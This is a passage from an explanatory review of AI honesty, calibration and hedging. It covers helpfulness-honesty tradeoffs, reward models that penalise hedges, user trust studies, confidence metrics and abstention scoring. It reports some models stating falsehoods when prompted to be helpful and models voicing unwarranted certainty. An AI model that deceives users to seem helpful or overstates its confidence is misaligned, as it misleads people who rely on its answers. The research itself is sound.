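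$$U_{\text{helpful}}(u) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid u)\, R(a)$$

where $\pi(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the tourist picks mushroom $a$ and $R(a)$ is its true score. Honesty is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Liu and colleagues assumed that a model chooses its statements by a weighted mixture of the two,

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

and estimated $\lambda$ from its choices. A model with $\lambda = 0$ cares only about truth and one with $\lambda = 1$ only about the tourist's lunch. The two can conflict. "Red is +1" is false if red scores 0, but it helps if it steers the tourist from a bitter blue mushroom to a red one.

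In the first of three experiments, models chose among 30 possible statements. Liu and colleagues could test only two models both before and after training on human preferences, and the training made both more honest and more helpful. Asking models to reason before choosing shifted several of them towards helpfulness, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.50 to 0.85 for Mixtral Instruct and from 0.68 to 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2. It also led most models to make more false statements. GPT-4's $\lambda$ barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.32, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout.

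In the second experiment, the models had to either make a given statement or stay silent. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo made no false statements, however useful, and made true ones mainly when they helped. When the prompt asked only for helpfulness, it made some false statements. When the third experiment replaced the mushrooms with houses and restaurant meals, the GPT models favoured honesty more.

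These models are now several generations old, so the estimates are of historical interest. The guide also always knows the scores, which is a larger limitation for unverifiable questions, because a guide who hasn't seen them can't tell which falsehood would help. Liu and colleagues took the honesty term from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose rule also forbids statements "for which you lack adequate evidence", but their formula measures only whether a statement is true. This makes no difference in the mushroom game, where the guide knows the scores, but applied to the council vote, the formula would rate a lucky guess as fully honest.

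### What a reply can offer without the answer

An assistant that can't give the answer can often give the user something else to act on:

- **A range.** "Schemes of this size usually take four to seven years, so 2031 is possible but not certain."
- **Conditions.** "If your house is north of the railway, it's inside the boundary."
- **A way to find out.** "The clerk's office can tell you how the vote went."
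- **What would change the answer.** "I'd expect approval, unless the highways department objected."

Each of these is a claim and needs its own grounds. A made-up range is no better than a made-up figure, though it looks more careful.

*HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score how helpful a model is when it can't fulfil a request. Its dataset, HoneSet, contains 930 queries that a language model can't fulfil on its own, such as a request for the live subscriber count of a YouTube channel. The six categories include recent information, faulty or incomplete questions, and tasks that need sight or hearing. A language model graded the replies on how well they explained the limitation, what guidance they gave and whether they suggested possible solutions, with less weight on the solutions.

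Gao and colleagues tried two ways of raising the scores. In the first, which needs no training, the model states what confuses it about the query, then uses that statement and a set of principles to rewrite its original reply. This raised GPT-4's score from 8.1 to 8.6 out of 10 and Mistral 7B's from 3.9 to 6.0, and used an average of 174 extra tokens per query. The second method trains the model in two stages, first on pairs of honest and dishonest replies, then on pairs of honest replies in which one is more useful. This raised Llama 3 8B's share of honest replies from 49.2% to 91.7% and its overall score from 5.0 to 8.2. Training on both kinds of pair at once raised them to only 82.5% and 6.6.

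The trained model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.7 to 7.3, while its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam barely changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to a tradeoff between honesty and other abilities, though they also suspect bias in how MT-Bench grades open-ended tasks. A more basic problem is that HoneSet contains only queries the model is meant to be unable to fulfil, so it can't be used to measure needless abstention. Some queries are also out of date, since an assistant with search can now look up a subscriber count, for example.

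*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model whose confidence is well calibrated but whose answers are wrong 25% of the time. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Hedging avoids that loss because the user still gets the information, provided that the user treats hedged answers with more caution than unhedged ones.

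Gao's scoring sheet may not reflect what users want. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight dimensions from existing evaluation frameworks, most of them designed by experts, match what users care about. They recruited 191 American caregivers to judge GPT-4o's replies to questions about children's infections. Each caregiver read three questions with two replies apiece, rated every reply on the eight dimensions and overall, and wrote comments.

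Before rating the replies, the caregivers ranked accuracy and credibility as most important, but their ratings did not match that ranking. The odds ratios below give the change in the odds of a higher overall rating for each extra point on a five-point scale, with the other dimensions held constant.

| Dimension | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 |
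| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 |
| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (not significant) |

The comments help to explain the low value of comprehensiveness. In 415 negative comments, caregivers complained 120 times that a reply was too long and 116 times that it lacked detail. The detail they wanted was often what to do next, which symptoms to watch for, when to see a doctor, where the information came from and why the advice made sense. An assistant can provide much of this without a diagnosis. For example, it can advise caregivers to go to hospital if the fever lasts beyond three days.

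The caregivers welcomed the disclaimer "please consult a medical professional" in replies about dosages or serious symptoms, but some found it patronizing in replies about basic facts, and one said that blanket disclaimers reduced confidence in the advice. This fits the builder's case, where a warning is more useful when a mistake would be more serious. However, Huang and colleagues didn't vary the stakes systematically, and only 41 comments mentioned disclaimers, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

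### Liking as a measure

The caregivers' ratings also show the main weakness of using liking as a measure. "Accuracy" in the study means perceived accuracy, because Huang and colleagues left out every dimension that takes medical expertise to judge. A caregiver could have rated confident, practical but wrong advice highly on every dimension. One person also gave all the ratings for each reply, so a good overall impression may have raised every score, and the odds ratios don't establish what caused the satisfaction.

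The consequences are greater when developers use liking to train models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If these people dislike hedges, the assistant learns to leave hedges out.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models rarely expressed any degree of confidence unless the prompt asked for it. When asked, they expressed certainty more often than doubt (20% of replies against 14%), and 47% of the answers they called certain were wrong.

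Zhou and colleagues then found that training on human preferences was a major contributor to this style. In the datasets used for such training, people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty.

Reward models show the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They took right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the results as follows:

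$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, contrary to the last part of this ranking. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues could partly remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without hedges, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then took that direction out of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computed its score:

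$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this change, the reward models scored direct answers higher when they could identify the right one, and hedged answers higher when they couldn't. This is close to what a developer would want for unverifiable questions. However, the correction changes only the scores, so the human preferences that produced the bias are still in the training data.

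A reward model can penalize honest doubt and still favor vague replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined reward models and language models used as graders, and reports that their preferences on vague replies differed from people's more than half the time. A hedged reply such as "Probably yes, but I haven't seen the result" makes a claim and signals uncertainty about it, while a vague one such as "Councils weigh many considerations in such cases" avoids making a claim. An assistant that learned to avoid hedging but not vagueness would give the builder nothing to act on.

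### How readers respond to hedges

People may dislike a hedge and still use it well. Zhou and colleagues tested this with difficult questions about capital cities, so that participants would have to rely on the wording of the reply. In one experiment, 25 people saw only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. They relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty or was a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. Readers therefore treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, even though models at the time omitted hedges by default.

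Further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with complete replies and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. One group's assistant expressed certainty only when it was right. Another group's assistant gave five wrong answers with phrases like "I'm sure" during the first 20 rounds, then did the same as the first group's. The second group scored lower, even in the later rounds, because the early errors had made people worse at using the assistant's reliable expressions of certainty.

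*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared confident replies with hedged ones and found that the hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers. Lower acceptance helps only when the additional answers people reject are wrong, so an experiment has to count rejections of right and wrong answers separately.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. When readers saw the model's ordinary explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the model's and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the experimenters worded each explanation to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though readers generally remained less well calibrated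 than the models. Part of the problem is therefore that a model's usual wording doesn't convey all the information the model has about its own reliability.

The benefit depends on how good that information is. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person who can't see the board describes a piece and an AI partner, GPT-4.1, places it. They asked participants whether they would accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column of the table is a rough calculation using the scoring from Zhou's game, a point for accepting a right placement and minus a point for accepting a wrong one.

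| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Points per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | −0.21 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | −0.08 |
| Message, description, and hedges placed only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | +0.04 |
| Message, description, and hedges placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | −0.10 |
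| The original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | +0.04 |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot without expressing doubt, because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Someone who asks about a council vote has nothing to compare the reply with, so the equivalent help would be the clerk's phone number or a link to the minutes.

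The researchers used the answer key, which no real assistant has, to hedge only wrong placements. They hedged about half of the wrong placements, and acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right placements fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The realistic version added a hedge whenever the model's belief was spread widely over the available pieces. On the recordings in this experiment, the model's belief separated right from wrong placements no better than chance. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Participants accepted the 13 right placements 49% of the time with the hedge and 87% without it, though this comparison is purely descriptive. They accepted the 29 wrong ones 41% of the time with the hedge and 57% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants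 were also judging recordings rather than working with the AI. The hedge had the same wording in both versions, so the difference between the versions came from which placements were hedged.

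## Calibration of stated confidence

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right, has to hold at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To test this, an evaluator needs a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

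$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If a fifth of all answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 85% and 65% of them are right, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated assistant has an ECE of zero.

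ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. More seriously, a model can bring its ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy on every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Suppose that assistants A and B each get 60 of 100 answers right. A says 60% every time. B says 90% on half its answers, of which 45 of 50 are right, and 30% on the rest, of which 15 of 50 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only B's stated confidence helps the user decide which answers to trust.

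The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does separate them. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For A, the squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for each of the 60 right answers and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for each of the 40 wrong ones, so the average is 0.24. For B, the squared errors total 4.5 for the answers at 90% and 10.5 for those at 30%, so the average is 0.15.

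The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assistant gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. Suppose it holds that an answer has probability $p$ of being right but states $q$. Its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the assistant states, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. If the assistant thinks the council has a 70% chance of approving, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 90% and 0.30 if it claims certainty. A rule that used the plain distance instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Because a proper rule favors honest reports, developers can also use one as a training reward. However, the rule only encourages the assistant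 to report its own probability, which may be badly wrong.

When answers fall into groups that share a stated confidence $p_k$, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

where $n_k$ is the size of a group, $a_k$ is the share of its answers that are right, and $a$ is the share right overall. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures how far the groups differ in accuracy and lowers the score when they do. The third depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.24 for both assistants. B earns its advantage of 0.09 entirely from the second part.

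Evaluators who want to measure only discrimination use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Assistant C in the table gives the same answers as B but says 99% where B says 90% and 60% where B says 30%, so the two have the same AUROC.

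| Assistant | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 99% or 60% | 0.195 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

C has a better Brier score than A even though it is overconfident on every answer and A is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who reports only the Brier score therefore can't tell readers whether to take an assistant's percentages literally.

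### How evaluators obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Evaluators can ask for it along with the answer or in a later message, as Şenol and colleagues do. The timing may affect the result, because in a later turn the model judges an answer that appears in the conversation as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, von der Wense and others have found that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

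*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that when Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o were told to answer as an expert, a layperson or a member of some demographic group, their stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes but their accuracy stayed the same.

Stated confidence also tends to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model gave confidences above 80%, in multiples of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. Median confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

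Evaluators with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid asking. A model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a whole answer to a question $q$ is a product:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the answer's tokens in order, and each probability is conditioned on the tokens before it. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. On the medical questions, token probabilities were also high but varied more than stated confidence, and in every model they were more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. Many companies don't give outsiders access to these probabilities. The probabilities also apply to specific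 wordings rather than meanings, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on answers meaning that the council approved the plan may split that probability between "approved" and "passed".

Repeated sampling avoids both problems. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and treats the share that agree as the model's confidence. Suppose an assistant answers the question about the council vote ten times. Nine replies might say that the plan passed, but only two give the count as seven to four. The sentence "It passed by seven votes to four" then contains one claim with 90% confidence and another with 20%. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and it can't detect a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

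### Words in place of numbers

Assistants usually express doubt with words such as "probably", which evaluators must convert into numbers before scoring them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for this. The prompt gives the model example phrases with scores between 0 and 1, taken from studies of how decisive such phrases sound to people. On short replies, the model's scores correlated with people's combined ratings at 0.884.

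Combined ratings describe an average reader, and individual readers may be far from the average. The builder deciding whether to order timber does best to do nothing if the chance of approval is below 60%, check if it is between 60% and 85%, and order if it is higher. Three builders who took "probably" to mean 55%, 70% and 90% would each do something different after reading the same reply. The same reader may also understand a word differently in a weather forecast and in a diagnosis. An assistant can remove most of this ambiguity by adding the number, as in "probably, about 70%".

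Even if everyone agreed on what "probably" means, an assistant could use the word carelessly. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, called a reply faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's own confidence in it. Their example is a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The hedge is faithful only if the model really is less certain of the year. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the score for a reply $R$ to a question $Q$ with $N$ claims as

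$$F_M(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}_M(A_n)\bigr|$$

where dec is the decisiveness of claim $A_n$ as a reader would perceive it, and $\text{conf}_M$ is the confidence of model $M$, usually estimated by repeated sampling. If the assistant says "It passed by seven votes to four" without a hedge, both claims have a decisiveness of 1, so with confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 the score is 1 − (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. Faithfulness is different from calibration because nothing in the formula refers to the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and states it flatly gets full marks.

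A model that is confident about most claims can score well by never hedging. To correct for this, researchers use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages scores evenly across confidence levels. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that never hedges would score 0.5, but a model that worded every claim as an even chance would score 0.75 by the same formula, because the average gap between its wording and its confidence would be 0.25. Its wording would be just as uninformative, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's words match its confidence at all.

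Models might still use hedges consistently, but in a way that differs from ordinary English. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling new replies and checking how many contradicted it. For each model and dataset, they averaged the confidence of sentences containing each phrase, such as "I think", and used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrases.

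The predictions worked fairly well within a dataset but less well across datasets. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.08 to 0.12. The confidence behind Gemini's phrases also varied very little from one phrase to another, so its small errors don't mean its choice of words is informative. Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With such models, a user can learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

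### People and chatbots on the same questions

People are often overconfident too, so a chatbot's errors are easier to judge when compared with theirs. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave the same tasks to people and to free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (initially called Bard) and, in the last two studies, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The researchers typed the questions into the ordinary chat interfaces, so they tested assistants rather than the underlying models alone.

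In five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, participants predicted American football results, predicted Oscar winners, identified quick sketches, answered trivia questions that were hard to look up, and answered questions about an unnamed university. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right. In the last three studies, they also estimated their total before the main round. "Calibration error" in these studies is the gap between a participant's estimated and actual totals, which is cruder than ECE because errors on individual questions can cancel out.

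The university questions come closest to those whose answers an assistant can't verify. One was whether the women's basketball team had a higher average grade than the men's, and the data weren't online. Each of the 30 questions had two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about 15 right. The human participants were 110 paid volunteers, and each chatbot took the test 100 times.

| | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
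|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Sonnet's advance estimate of its overall score was nearly perfect, but its confidence on individual questions separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Assistant A showed much the same pattern. The people and the other chatbots did little better than Sonnet on individual questions.

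Calibration varied widely across tasks. On the football games, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted it would get 67.1% right and got 66.4%, while people predicted 58.7% and got 60.6%. But individual people often guessed too high or too low, and their average calibration error was 15.7 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT. In the sketching task, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted it would identify 10.0 of 20 drawings, identified 0.9, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, but its estimate rose from 13.2 before the task to 16.1 after it. People's average estimate fell from 13.1 to 12.9, closer to the 12.4 they had identified.

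In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news story on the study, Bittel emphasizes this failure to learn from experience, but Claude Haiku's estimates did improve after both sets of factual questions. The paper's main conclusion is also milder than the headline. In 24 comparisons of calibration error, the chatbots did better than people 13 times, equally well 4 times and worse 7 times. All the models tested are now old, and Cash and colleagues caution that repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent in the way that different people are, which makes the statistical tests less reliable.

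### Measurements of newer models

Companies publish little that would update these results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include some, which showed that training on human preferences had made calibration worse.

*ConfidenceBench*, an independent study by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence level in the same reply. A volunteer with internet access also took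 the test, with one minute per question.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each participant would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as assistant A does.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
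| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus and Gemini Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini Pro gave more right answers and Opus's confidence was more informative. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, improving the Brier score by 0.103 over stating a constant confidence, compared with 0.079 for Opus. Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 55% every time. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether its answers were right. It is newer than several models that beat it, so calibration doesn't always improve with newer releases.

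On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25% and were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. This is encouraging, but the prompt made it easier by telling models that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". A model only had to detect that it was guessing to find a suitable number, whereas a user who asks about the kiosk provides neither the options nor the number. The test is also small, its human baseline is a single person, and companies have released newer models since.

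*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used more questions but older models, all from 2024 and 2025. The 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. This would happen if the models' confidence responded too weakly to difficulty.

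Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, when the real probability was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, reasoning training made abstention worse, though estimating a known kind of risk is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer.

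### When there is nothing to score

ECE and the Brier score require that each stated confidence refer to an answer and that the answer can be marked right or wrong. Replies to unverifiable questions often fail to meet one of these conditions.

An abstention contains no answer, so it isn't clear what a confidence attached to it refers to. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 after a reply with no substantive answer. Among 14 models, the share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%. When they gave a nonzero value, eleven models mostly gave 1, apparently as a flag, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95, probably to express confidence in the decision to abstain. An evaluator who read that 0.95 as confidence in a wrong answer would record severe overconfidence in a model that had behaved well. Şenol and colleagues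 therefore calculate calibration only on unqualified answers.

A drawback of this solution is that each model is scored on a different set of questions, depending partly on which ones it answers. An assistant that answers only when it is nearly certain may look well calibrated on a handful of easy questions, so evaluators should report the number of answers alongside the score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead keep every question and replace any reply without a usable choice with a random answer at 25% confidence. That works for multiple choice, but an open question has no equivalent number. The method also treats abstentions and refusals alike, and most of the missing answers about book passages came from models that declined on copyright grounds.

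Every substantive answer to a question about an invented entity is wrong, so a calibration score on these questions measures only how low the model's confidence is. It can't measure discrimination, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

A long reply contains many claims, so "I'm 90% sure" at the end could refer to a typical claim, the main conclusion or the whole text. If an assistant makes ten independent claims and is 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Evaluators can split the reply into claims and score each one, as the faithfulness measures do, but the claims are seldom independent. For example, ten statements about the Tenants' Charter of 1974 would all be false if there was no such charter. How to define confidence and correctness for long replies is an open research problem, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von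 der Wense. They propose that developers report calibration now for short answers, mathematics and code, where both are easy to define.

Some questions have an answer that arrives too late for the evaluator, or never arrives. Evaluators can then use several kinds of indirect evidence:

- **Forecasts that resolve sooner.** Cash and colleagues collected predictions for the Oscars the day before the ceremony. Such forecasts are a true test of calibration and can't leak from training data, but good calibration on next week's events may not carry over to whether the homes will be finished by 2031.
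- **Known frequencies.** LifeEval compares each stated probability with official American life tables, so nobody has to wait for a death. An evaluator could do the same for council votes with records of how often such plans pass. This shows whether the assistant knows the general odds, though not whether it weighs the details of a particular case properly.
- **Consistency.** If an assistant gives a 70% chance that the homes will be finished by 2031 and a 60% chance that they will be finished by 2032, at least one number is wrong. A consistent set of numbers can still be wrong throughout.
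- **Expert judgement.** Planning officers could give their own probabilities for comparison. Close agreement would show that the assistant reasons like the experts, who may share its mistakes.

None of this evidence helps determine whether the housing plan is fair. An assistant could say it is 70% sure the plan is fair, but no later event or record of similar cases would show whether 70% was the right number.

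## Points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A points scheme can score an abstention, which ECE and the Brier score can't. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away $k$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this amount is positive, which happens when

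$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold $t$. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above $t$. An evaluator who wants a particular threshold can rearrange the formula to get the penalty, $k = t/(1-t)$. The last column of the table shows an assistant's expected score for answering "Yes" to the question about the council vote, given that such plans pass 70% of the time.

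| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Expected points for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions that the assistant gets right, doesn't penalize wrong answers. Its confidence threshold for answering is zero, so guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

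The builder's payoffs fit the same formula. He stood to gain £100 from timber he could use and lose £400 on timber he couldn't, so the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. A flat "yes" was therefore worth more to him than silence only if the chance of approval was above 80%.

Some evaluators give partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. The two methods are equivalent, because adding $k$ to every score and dividing by $1+k$ leaves a right answer at 1, moves a wrong answer to 0 and gives an abstention $t$. Half a point for "I don't know" therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Both produce the same rankings, although an assistant that always abstains scores 0 out of 100 with the penalty and 50 with the half point.

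To score well, an assistant needs confidence estimates that separate the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Assistants A and B from the discussion of calibration both got 60 of 100 questions right, but A gave every answer 60% confidence, while B gave half its answers 90% and the rest 30%. The table shows the best expected score for each assistant if it uses its confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain.

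| Penalty | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (answers everything) | 60 (answers everything) |
| 1 | 20 (answers everything) | 40 (answers 50 questions) |
| 3 | 0 (abstains on everything) | 30 (answers 50 questions) |

A penalty for wrong answers can distinguish A from B, which accuracy alone can't do. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the scheme shows only whether an assistant's confidence was above or below the threshold.

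### SimpleQA and its F-score

Even a tiny penalty can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Per 100 questions, their scores are equal when

$$24 - 75k = 22 - 26k$$

which gives $k = 2/49$, or about 0.04. The newer model comes out ahead unless a wrong answer costs less than a twenty-fifth of what a right one earns. Because OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, the exact break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06.

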